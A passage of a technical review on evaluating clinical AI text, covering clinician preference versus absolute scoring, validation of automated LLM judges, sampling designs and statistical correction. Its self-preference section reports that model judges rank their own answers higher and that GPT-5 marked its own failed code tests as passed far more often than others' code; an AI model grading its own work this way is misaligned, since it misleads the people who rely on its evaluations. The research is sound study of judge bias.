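These percentages probably overstate how well preference tracks safety, because the same clinician supplied both the choice and the scores. A clinician who likes an answer may also score it as safer because of the halo effect, and an error the clinician missed affects neither judgment. The study does show that a preference often carries no information about safety, since so many pairs are tied on safety. It cannot show that good presentation causes clinicians to choose dangerous answers. To test that, researchers could plant an error in the better-written answer of each pair and count how often clinicians still prefer it, with a separate group of physicians confirming how serious the error is.

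### Why the better text may not be safe

Suppose physicians always prefer a note without a serious error to a note with one, and otherwise choose at random. If system A makes serious errors in a share p of its notes and system B in a share q, independently of each other, physicians prefer A with probability

½ + (q − p)/2

If A never makes a serious error and B makes one in 5% of notes, physicians prefer A 52.5% of the time. They also prefer A 52.5% of the time if A makes a serious error in 20% of notes and B in 25%. A hospital could safely use A only in the first case, but it could not distinguish the two cases however many comparisons it collected. Even detecting a preference of 52.5% takes more than 3,000 comparisons.

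Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing every choice in which the clinician scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley-Terry model. This corrects contradictions between choices and scores, but it still treats one answer as preferable when both are dangerous.

Deciding whether to release a system therefore requires absolute judgments. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that drafts notes from consultations and checked 356 of its 7,545 notes. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated from 0 to 5 how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. A hospital can set a limit on such a scale before the study begins.

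Tracking a system over time also requires absolute judgments. If a hospital compares each release only with the previous one, it may find four improvements in a row without learning whether any release was good enough. Uncertainty also accumulates, and after four equally precise comparisons the standard error of the total change is twice that of a single comparison. Comparing every release with the same old texts avoids this and keeps the results from shifting if physicians become stricter, but it still measures only change relative to those texts.

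### Combining comparisons with scores

Comparison works best for choosing between similar versions of one system, such as two prompts for the same model. Both versions may earn a 4 on nearly every note, and the hospital only has to pick one. The hospital should first establish that at least one version is safe and let physicians record a tie.

Several designs combine relative and absolute judgments. The "none" option in CLEVER is the simplest, though it does not show what is wrong with the texts or how badly they fail. *Evaluation of Abstractive Summarisation Models with Machine Translation in Deliberative Processes* (2021) compared six summaries of each debate by best-worst scaling and then collected absolute scores for two of them. This saves effort, but in clinical work a rare dangerous error may well be in one of the unscored texts. Tang and colleagues had workers also rate the gap between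 the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, which raised reliability further but still gave only relative information.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to set the scale. Experts compared half of all possible pairs within each category. Paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on then served as reference points for converting the comparison scores to a scale from 1 to 5. Two statistical methods produced almost the same final scores. A clinical team could use notes with known errors as reference points, but the scores would still measure general quality, so a note that is excellent apart from one wrong dose could score near the top.

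For most hospitals, the cheapest way to get both scores and a comparison is to ask for them in one sitting. Palm and colleagues had two specialists score both the software's note and the physician's note for each of 97 visits, which gave 388 sets of scores. Once a physician has read the record and both notes, choosing the better note takes a few more seconds. A ten-second question after each case would add less than an hour to the earlier design with 322 cases and about 80 hours of work.

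## Automated judges checked against clinicians

Scoring texts and comparing them both take clinicians' reading time. An automated judge, a language model that does the scoring, would save most of that time, so a hospital could test every new release of a system. But someone must first show that the model's scores mean the same as a clinician's, which requires ratings from clinicians.

### Scoring with the physicians' own questionnaire

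Researchers usually give the model the same material that a physician rater gets. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, did this with PDSQI-9, the questionnaire that supplied many of the earlier rating times. Their prompt contained the patient's notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor who would read it, and the full questionnaire with its anchors. The model had to return one score per quality in a machine-readable format. Some versions of the prompt also included up to five example summaries with physicians' scores.

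The team used 160 of the 200 summaries from the original PDSQI-9 study to develop the judges and kept 40 for testing. Single judges scored each test summary seven times. The team then compared the median of the seven runs with the median of the seven physicians' scores:

| Judge | ICC with the physicians' median | Seconds per rating | Cost per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 22 | $0.05 |
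| Three o3-mini models in discussion | 0.768 | 69 | $0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no examples | 0.762 | 35 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 12 | $0.03 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.698 | 14 | $0.10 |
| One physician | – | 600 | $50 |

The $50 cost per rating is based on physician pay of $300 an hour. At $100 an hour, a rating would cost about $17. Seven runs of the best judge cost 35 cents, so the judge would still be roughly 50 times cheaper.

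The two best single judges, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. For one summary, the physicians' median score for synthesis was 2. GPT-4o gave it a 5, and its explanation cited how well the summary integrated the information, while o3-mini gave it a 2 because the statements were only loosely grouped. Discussion between models did not help. In one case, two o3-mini models agreed on a 5 for organization, although o3-mini alone had given a 3, the same as the physicians.

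The best judge was also lenient. Its scores usually matched the physicians' median or were one point higher. The ICC in the table measures consistency, so it doesn't reflect this leniency, which would matter to a hospital with a cut-off score.

### Why a panel's median flatters the judge

It is tempting to set the judge's 0.818 beside the reliability of a single physician on PDSQI-9, which is about 0.57, and conclude that the judge is better than a physician. But the median of seven physicians contains much less noise than one physician's score, so anyone will agree with it more closely. If R is the reliability of one physician, the expected correlation between that physician and the average of k colleagues is

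R / √(R + (1 − R)/k)

With R = 0.57, a physician's ratings correlate at 0.57 with one colleague's and at 0.72 with the average of seven colleagues' ratings. The published ICC describes the average of two raters, here the judge and the panel. On that basis, the physician's 0.72 corresponds to an ICC of 0.82 to 0.84. The judge's 0.818 is therefore about what one more physician would have achieved.

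That would still be a useful result for 35 cents. Croxford and colleagues also added the judge as an eighth rater and substituted it for each physician in turn, and the panel's ICC did not change significantly. This is limited evidence of the judge's quality, because replacing one of seven raters has little effect on a panel's ICC even if the replacement is mediocre.

The ICC probably also mixes different qualities. With 40 summaries, its 95% interval should be about 0.66 to 0.90, but the published interval is 0.772 to 0.854. An interval that narrow would take about 300 pairs of scores, which suggests that the calculation pooled the scores for all the qualities. If so, part of a judge's agreement with clinicians can come just from giving high scores for comprehensibility, where nearly every summary does well, and lower ones for synthesis.

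*MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, has the same mismatch. It reports an ICC of 0.47 between clinicians and a jury of models, and 0.43 between clinicians, but the first is for the jury against the clinicians' average and the second is for pairs of clinicians. Twenty clinicians scored answers to patients' questions and visit notes, with at least two clinicians per text. Both figures are ICCs for the average of two raters, and 0.43 corresponds to only 0.27 for one clinician, which is poor agreement. If another clinician had taken the jury's place, the expected ICC would be about 0.50, so the jury was roughly as good as a clinician.

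### Training a judge on one panel's scores

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested how well models can predict, from a written rubric alone, how a panel applies it. Their dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave in seven earlier studies to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. It mostly covers diagnosis and treatment decisions, though one task covers consultation notes.

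The team then trained its own judge, PrecepTron, from Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. It used a light form of fine-tuning, which adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each task needed physician scores from only 2 to 46 cases. The table shows how often each judge came close to the physicians' score, meaning within one point on the 0–5 diagnosis scale or within 10% of the maximum on other scales:

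| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published teaching cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Treatment decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
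| Emergency diagnosis | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

The three leading models, all since superseded, disagreed with the physicians and with each other. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini gave the answers an average of 74% of the maximum score, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave them 59% and Claude 57%. No model was consistently strict. Claude scored the teaching cases 17 percentage points below the physicians and the emergency cases 4 percentage points above them. A hospital therefore can't measure a judge's strictness on one task and use that to correct its scores on another.

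Fine-tuning raised agreement by 4 to 15 percentage points, with the largest gain coming from training on 93 scored answers to two cases. Putting examples in the prompt worked less well. Five examples lowered Qwen's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and examples also made GPT-4o slightly worse on PDSQI-9.

The team also had to rebalance the training data because most of the physicians' scores were high. Without this step, a judge for consultation notes was about as accurate, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because it gave the most common scores more often.

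PrecepTron fell short of the physicians on two tasks, diagnostic reasoning (61% against 67%) and treatment decisions (80% against 95%). The first test set had only four cases and the second only three, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do on new cases. In emergency diagnosis, fine-tuning raised agreement but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, below the physicians' 0.66. Claude matched or slightly beat PrecepTron on three of the five tasks without fine-tuning. The comparison with physicians again favours the judges, because they had to match a reconciled or average score where there was one, while the physician figures are for individual physicians.

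Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to rescore five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. It reproduced their main findings, such as GPT-4 matching or outperforming physicians who used conventional resources. This shows that PrecepTron had learned each panel's standard, but if a panel scored too generously, PrecepTron will too.

PrecepTron gave one answer a 5, a score meant for lists that include the correct diagnosis, even though the answer had missed it. GPT-5 had seen only the opening words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, and it suggested three heart rhythm disorders, one of them caused by an overactive thyroid. The patient had an abnormal passage between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. Buckley and colleagues call the score a borderline judgment and suspect that it reflects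 the leniency of the physicians' grading.

Cheap automated scoring can also expose weaknesses in the rubric. When the team gave GPT-5 each case in increments, it needed only about the first 40 words to reach 80% of the maximum score on all four diagnostic reasoning cases. Physicians could have applied that rubric with perfect reliability and still not learned whether a model uses the rest of the patient's information. The experiment required thousands of scores, which would have been too expensive to collect from human raters.

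### Writing the criteria once per case

Another approach is to have clinicians write the criteria and a language model apply them. Shah and colleagues did this for the 823 cases in their documentation study. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five generated notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote weighted criteria for a good note about that consultation.

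A rubric passed only if the model's scores reproduced the clinician's choice. The model scored the best and worst notes three times each, and the best note's lowest score had to be higher than the worst note's highest. A little over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. The reported median gap of 83 points between best and worst notes is partly a result of this filter, which removed rubrics that failed to separate the two.

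With rubrics, the cost of clinician time depends on the number of cases rather than the number of notes. The clinicians' 919 hours cost about $92,000 at $100 an hour, or $112 per case. Seven versions of the system each wrote ten notes per case, for a total of 57,610, so the clinicians' work cost $1.60 per note. If a physician needed four minutes to rate each note directly, rating every note once would cost about $384,000. Rubrics cost less than direct rating from about the 17th note per case, and evaluating an eighth version of the system would need no new clinician time.

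To see whether clinicians were needed even for the criteria, Shah and colleagues had a model write a rubric for each case at two cents apiece. They ranked the ten notes for a case by each rubric and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Versions of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | Clinician's and model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
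| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

In the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. But about two thirds of this convergence came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The notes had improved so much that at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, and rankings of nearly perfect notes are mostly noise. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to better model-written rubrics. However, the model wrote only one rubric per case, so only the notes changed between versions.

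The same language model also applied every rubric. The figures therefore show how similarly two sets of criteria rank notes when one model interprets both, and no clinician scored the notes to check the result. (Canvas Medical, which makes the documentation system, funded the study.)

A fixed rubric can also miss new kinds of error. Every criterion in the study rewards something the note should do. If a new version of the system invents a splint, as the model in the Seoul emergency study did, the note loses points only when a criterion covers that error. Clinicians would need to read some notes from each new version and add criteria for the errors they find.

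### The wider record

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used automated judges, 46 of them from the first two months of 2026. Two thirds used a model from OpenAI. Only a small share of the studies supplied figures for each measure of agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
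| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians are respectable, but a result can depend heavily on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert is very easy when experts disagree, because either answer counts as correct.

Small changes in the text can also lower a judge's agreement with human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. Judges tend to do better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics, and worse on open-ended material such as counselling. The studies differ in too many ways for Li and colleagues to recommend a particular design.

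### Shared blind spots

A model that judges a note written by itself or a closely related model may miss errors because both lack the knowledge to spot them. Li and colleagues list this among the main ways that automated judges fail. It is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, tested a judge on a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answered patients' questions before and after surgery. The judge and the chatbot used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two physicians reviewed each of 1,285 real exchanges and settled their disagreements. They found 357 inappropriate responses, including incomplete ones. The judge flagged 322 of these and missed 35, or about one in ten.

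The judge caught most errors even though it used the same model as the system it was judging. A separate library of approved clinical guidance and a prompt that physicians had refined on 132 practice questions helped it do so. Collaco and colleagues did not run a judge from another company on the same exchanges, so it is unclear whether the 35 misses came from gaps shared by the judge and the system or whether any model would have missed the same errors.

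Automated judges can spot blatant errors. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models flagged almost all of 35 plausible answers written to contradict medical consensus. A real note is more likely to have a wrong date or a missing medicine, which a judge can find only by checking the note against the patient's record.

### Self-preference

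There is much more evidence that judges favour their own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias is

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

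If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is 2. Every judge ranks the same answer, so writing a good answer does not in itself raise a model's bias score.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Using a rubric and hiding who wrote each answer did little to prevent this. The average bias was 1.26 places without a rubric, and it was slightly smaller when the judges were told who wrote each answer. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or a familiar idea of a good answer. They also ranked longer answers higher, with a doubling of length associated with a rise of 1.31 places.

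The comparison is with other models, and physicians had not finished their own review. A judge that ranks its own answer higher than the other models do could occasionally be right.

Models can favor their own answers even when they grade against yes/no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and each other's answers on HealthBench, the test set with physician-written criteria. Compared with a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 points too many out of 100, and a small Google model gave itself nearly 11 too many. Two Meta models showed no such preference. The bias was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy.

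Unlike HealthBench responses, computer code can be given objectively correct grades. GPT-5 wrongly marked failed tests as passed 20 times as often for its own code as for code by unrelated models. Part of this difference arose because GPT-5's rare coding mistakes were hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared code of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups and about 7 in the next hardest, and GPT-5 did not favour its own code in the easiest group.

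Two of the clinical studies found no self-preference. Buckley and colleagues looked for it on four tasks, and in the PDSQI-9 study GPT-4o scored its own summaries lower than another judge did. Both studies had judges score texts against detailed rubrics, while Ansari and colleagues had them rank answers against each other. Pombal and colleagues also found much more self-preference in direct comparisons than in scoring. Pairwise comparison helps when physicians give every note a 4, but it seems to carry a greater risk of self-preference when the judge is a model.

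A hospital choosing between two vendors should therefore not use either vendor's model as the only judge. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Missed omissions

Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because detecting them requires knowledge of what the text should have contained. In another experiment that Genovese and colleagues review, five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, they matched the clinicians' label 98% of the time for agreement with medical consensus, 70% for the extent of possible harm, and only 68% for missing content. One model matched the label for missing content just 13% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

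Genovese and colleagues also describe VeriFact, which splits a hospital summary into statements and checks each one against the patient's record. It agreed with clinicians on 93% of sentences, but checking a text statement by statement does not detect facts that the text leaves out. For the validation, three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, which would cost about $162,000 at $100 an hour.

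Automated judges do better when they are told which facts to look for. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a jury of ten models to check whether hospital summaries contained certain key facts. The jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The jury was at least comparable to a single physician, but the intervals overlap (0.66 to 0.92 and 0.49 to 0.83), so this does not show that it was better. Choosing the key facts is harder than finding them in the text, and a clinician has to choose them for every patient in the sample.

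### When the judge changes

An automated judge's scoring can change overnight when its provider updates the model, whereas a physician's standards may drift over months. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these studies followed one judge through an update. It comes from differences between models using the same rubric, such as the 17-point gap between Gemini's and Claude's average scores for diagnostic reasoning. If a hospital replaced its judge between two releases of a documentation system, such a shift could easily hide a real decline in the system's quality or make it look as if quality had declined when it had not.

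This is fairly easy to prevent. A judge that runs on the hospital's own computers changes only when the hospital changes it. With a commercial model, the hospital can keep a set of texts that physicians have already scored and run the old and new versions of the judge on them. At five cents per rating, 200 texts would cost $10. The set needs new texts from time to time, because clinical guidelines change and newer systems make different mistakes.

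### The work left for experts

Physicians still have to score the responses used to test a judge, and a judge that works on one hospital's task may fail on another's. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 responses from weak and strong systems, each scored by at least two physicians. At the earlier estimate of $18 per rating, two ratings each for 100 summaries would cost $3,600. A sample of that size is enough to detect a judge whose scores differ greatly from the physicians' scores.

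A sample of 100 summaries is not enough to show that the judge catches dangerous errors. If the sample contains ten serious errors and the judge finds all of them, it could still be missing up to a quarter of such errors in general, since a judge that misses 26% would find all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Physicians can test the judge on more errors by planting realistic mistakes and omissions in good summaries. If it catches all of 60 planted errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 5%, at least for errors of that kind.

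Once the judge is in use, physicians can concentrate on the texts it flags. At the Mayo Clinic, it flagged 372 of the 1,285 exchanges. Physicians who read only those would have done 29% of the reading and found 90% of the inappropriate responses. The other 35 inappropriate responses were among the 913 exchanges the judge passed, about one in 26. Physicians therefore also need to read a random sample of the passed exchanges, which lets them correct the judge's error rate statistically. They must also assess how much harm each missed error could do, because the 35 could range from a clumsy reply about parking to wrong advice about a blood thinner.

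## Sampling and statistical correction

Even with a good automated judge, physicians have to rate some of the texts. A team can learn more from those ratings by choosing carefully which physicians rate which texts, and by combining the physicians' scores with the judge's.

### Who rates which texts

Suppose six physicians are available to rate 60 notes. In a fully crossed design, every physician rates every note, which takes 360 ratings. The cheapest alternative gives each physician ten different notes and takes only 60 ratings, but then nobody can tell whether a physician with a low average is strict or received worse notes.

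Overlap between raters solves this. In a balanced incomplete block design, which statisticians developed for farm trials in the 1930s, every note gets the same number of ratings and every pair of raters shares the same number of notes. Six physicians form 15 pairs, so each pair can share four notes:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 | 17–20 |
| B | | 21–24 | 25–28 | 29–32 | 33–36 |
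| C | | | 37–40 | 41–44 | 45–48 |
| D | | | | 49–52 | 53–56 |
| E | | | | | 57–60 |

Physicians A and B both rate notes 1 to 4, A and C both rate notes 5 to 8, and so on. Each physician rates 20 notes. A partial overlap with the same workload is a shared core, in which all six rate the same 12 notes and then divide the other 48 among themselves. With the variances from Kishore's simulated data, the designs compare as follows:

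| Design | Ratings | Standard error of the system's average | Standard error of the difference in strictness between two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 60 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Shared core of 12 | 120 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Balanced pairs | 120 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Fully crossed | 360 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Six times as many ratings hardly make the system's average more precise, because the notes and the physicians stay the same. Overlap mainly provides information about the physicians. Two physicians in these data typically differ in strictness by about half a point, so an estimate of strictness with a standard error of 0.50 is nearly useless.

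The core and balanced-pair designs measure strictness equally well. With balanced pairs, every note has a second reader, who may catch an error the first one missed. If a physician drops out, each of that physician's notes still has one rating, whereas the core design leaves eight notes with none. The core design, however, provides six-physician averages for 12 notes, which are more useful for testing an automated judge.

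### One rater for each patient's notes

Most evaluations have notes from several systems for the same patient, and the way a team assigns them to raters can change which system ranks first. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this with machine translation. Three professional translators marked the errors in every system's version of each of 181 documents, with 15 versions in German and 13 in Chinese. Riley and colleagues then used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies. They measured stability as the probability that every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction when the study is repeated.

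Rankings of translation systems were much more stable when one rater rated all the systems' translations of a document than when raters received translations at random. For German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking. Giving each rater equally many translations from every system, but of different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. Differences in strictness between raters therefore seem to cause much of the instability, and raters' reactions to particular documents seem to cause some of the rest. Giving one physician all the notes about a patient also saves reading time.

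A team that has assigned its texts to raters badly can correct some of the resulting error with z-scores, which subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation. In the translation data this helped most when the assignment was random, and Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly for well-designed studies. In clinical work, if one physician rated all the notes on intensive care patients, z-scores would erase any real drop in quality in those notes. A z-score of −1 also no longer corresponds to an anchor on the rating scale, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether a note was dangerous.

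Rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice, in line with the earlier results. Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for German, but dividing it very unequally did so for Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares. That is sensible for a clinical panel, because a stable ranking can still be wrong if it mostly reflects one physician's taste.

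### Extra ratings where physicians disagree

The number of ratings can also vary between texts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten physicians judge five models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. All ten judged the answers to the same 200 randomly chosen questions. For each of the other 3,600, two physicians judged the answers, and the tenth stepped in when those two disagreed on at least one of the five.

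Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the core answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. On the other questions, the first two physicians to rate each question left 2,770 of 18,000 answers undecided, and a tenth physician settled 2,537 of these. The published counts imply that the tenth physician read about 1,400 of the 3,600 questions. Getting a third rating for every question would have taken about 2,200 more readings.

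If nobody abstains, this saving does not change any yes/no label, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. But one physician cast the deciding vote on 13% of all the labels in the dataset, so the labels on contested answers reflect that physician's habits. Rotating the role would avoid this. A team also has to leave the extra ratings out when it calculates agreement, since they come only from questions with at least one undecided answer.

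Adding a third rating only when the first two disagree can bias the average on a Likert scale. Suppose one physician in ten notices a dangerous error in a note and rates the note 1, while the others rate it 5. The true average is 4.6, but this rule raises the expected average to 4.7 because the third rating is usually a 5. Averaging only the first two ratings prevents the bias. It would also be better to show the third physician the suspected error than to ask for another rating.

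### Reading more of the risky texts

Stratified sampling divides the texts into groups and samples each group at its own rate. Philipp and colleagues grouped questions by whether any of the five models had reproduced the reference answer word for word. They took 20% of their sample from the questions with a match, so that the physicians spent most of their time on answers that a computer could not check. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct on 92.5% of the questions with a match, 59.2% of those without one and 66.0% overall.

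As Philipp and colleagues point out, such an overall figure does not estimate accuracy on the full pool of 26,598 questions. That estimate requires weighting each group by its share of the pool. If half of the questions in the pool had a match, the model's accuracy on the full pool would be about 76%.

Weighting matters even more when an automated judge picks out risky notes. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 notes, and serious errors occur in 30% of the flagged notes and 1% of the rest. The true error rate is 3.9%. If physicians can read 100 notes, a simple random sample estimates the rate with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The best split is 34 flagged and 66 unflagged notes, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. A simple random sample would need about 205 notes to match that. Most of the reading still goes to unflagged notes because there are nine times as many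 of them, so even a low error rate among them affects the total. Without the weights, the team would report an error rate of about 11%.

A hospital that only wants to find and correct errors can read just the flagged notes, but it then has to assume an error rate for the others. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit that flagged 286 of the 1,047 items in a clinical test set. Physicians reviewed a sample of the flagged items and put the share with wrong labels at 48% to 99%. Assuming no errors in the 761 unflagged items gave an overall error rate of 13% to 27%. For a corrected set of labels, assuming an error rate of about 5% in the unflagged items gave 6% to 13.5% overall.

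Both assumptions favour the original labels, which makes the comparison cautious. In a safety study, however, it would be unsafe to assume that unread notes contain no errors. If reviewers read 60 randomly chosen unflagged notes and found no errors, they could replace that assumption with an upper bound of about 5% on the share of unflagged notes with errors.

A team can also give each text its own chance of selection. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which experts are most likely to label the texts about which the automated predictions leave the most uncertainty. Methods of this kind usually weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a note with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten notes. Brawand and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased and that its confidence intervals are valid in large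 samples. In small samples, a single note that the automated judge scores confidently but wrongly can shift the estimate sharply. If that note had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and is selected, it counts as a hundred notes. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every text limits this problem.

### Choosing and stopping as the scores come in

Adaptive designs use early scores to decide what physicians rate next. They save effort when some systems are clearly worse, but they can leave a system with a score that is too low by chance. Suppose a team rates ten notes from each of two equally good systems, where note scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and drops the system with the lower average. On average, the dropped system's score will be 0.18 points below its true quality, and no later ratings will correct it.

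Adaptive comparisons have a similar weakness. The sorting algorithm in the radiology experiment inferred some results from others, so the radiologists didn't have to compare most of the possible pairs. If they made a mistake in one comparison, the results inferred from it can also be wrong. A safer procedure is to use adaptive ratings only to choose the finalists, then compare the finalists on new patients.

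If a team tests for significance five times as the ratings arrive and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will find a significant difference between two identical systems about 14% of the time. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at every test lowers this to 5%. A study that stops early will still tend to exaggerate the difference, because it is most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap.

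Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, mention a rule that stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough. This is less risky than a rule that depends on which system is ahead, but it can stop too early when scores are bunched. If the first 20 notes all get a 5, the estimated spread is zero and a simple version of the rule stops at once. The problem is worse when counting errors. A team that reads until it finds the first serious error, then divides one by the number of notes read, will on average report an error rate of about 4.7% when the true rate is 1%.

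### Simulated smaller budgets

A team that only wants to rank systems may need few ratings per text. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 28 systems' answers to 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays, 2,800 answers in total. Three medical students from a pool of 26 judged each answer, and a physician had checked each student's first five answers.

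Soni and Demner-Fushman then simulated smaller budgets by keeping only two ratings or one rating per answer. They ranked the systems again with MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and which label is most likely to be right. When systems were ranked on whether their answers addressed the question, the Kendall correlation between the new and full rankings was 0.91 with two ratings per answer and 0.96 with one.

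One rating cannot really be better than two, so the difference between these figures is presumably chance. Both figures are also too high, because the full ranking includes the ratings that the simulation kept. Every system still had 100 answers, so the simulation did not test the effect of having fewer patients. It does suggest that single ratings can rank a varied set of systems, even though the students agreed only modestly about individual answers (Fleiss' kappa 0.35).

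The estimated rate of serious errors was much less stable. With the same three ratings, the share of answers that contradicted the patient's record was 3.6% by majority vote and 14.0% by MACE. A hospital would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth, and it cannot learn this from the ranking of systems. Medical students may also miss contradictions that an experienced physician would notice.

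### Correcting a judge with a few ratings

An automated judge can do more than point out risky texts. In prediction-powered inference, its scores become part of the estimate, and a small sample of human ratings corrects their bias. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 summaries:

1. The judge scores all of them, with an average of 4.30.
2. Physicians rate a random sample of 100, with an average of 4.05.
3. The judge's average for those same 100 is 4.35, so the mean gap, human minus machine, is −0.30.
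4. Adding the gap to the judge's overall average gives 4.00.

The judge's leniency cancels out. The result is slightly lower than the physicians' own average because the judge scored the 100 summaries a little higher than the rest.

A poor judge would add noise, so later versions of the method multiply its scores by a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (judge's average for all texts) + average over rated texts of (human score − λ × judge's score)

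If λ is 0, the judge plays no part. Let h and j be the standard deviations of the human and the judge's scores, and r the correlation between them. With n rated texts and very many unrated ones, the judge's overall average is practically exact, and the variance of the estimate is

(h² − 2λrhj + λ²j²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rh/j, and substituting that value leaves

h²(1 − r²) / n

Without the judge, the variance would be h²/n, so using the judge multiplies it by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the factor is 0.51, so 51 ratings with the judge give the same precision as 100 without it. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes 91. If the weight λ were fixed at 1 and both sets of scores had the same spread, a judge with a correlation below 0.5 would make the estimate less precise than the ratings alone.

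*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a formula for the share of ratings saved when the number of texts is limited. With L rated texts, U unrated texts and a correlation of r, the share is r² × U/(L + U). For 100 rated and 400 unrated texts, a correlation of 0.7 saves 39% of ratings.

Gao and colleagues also tested the method on six sets of machine translations. When they compared systems using only the scores of a language-model judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. The usual significance test was unreliable in small samples. In simulations with 20 rated texts, it found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of the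 differences between the systems, stayed near 5%, but it assumes the differences are symmetric.

A team also has to estimate r before deciding how many ratings to buy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides sample-size formulas, which reduce to the ordinary ones if the judge is uninformative. A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of r. With 50 rated texts and an observed correlation of 0.55, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.72, so the saving could be anywhere from 10% to 52%.

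### The limit that rater noise sets

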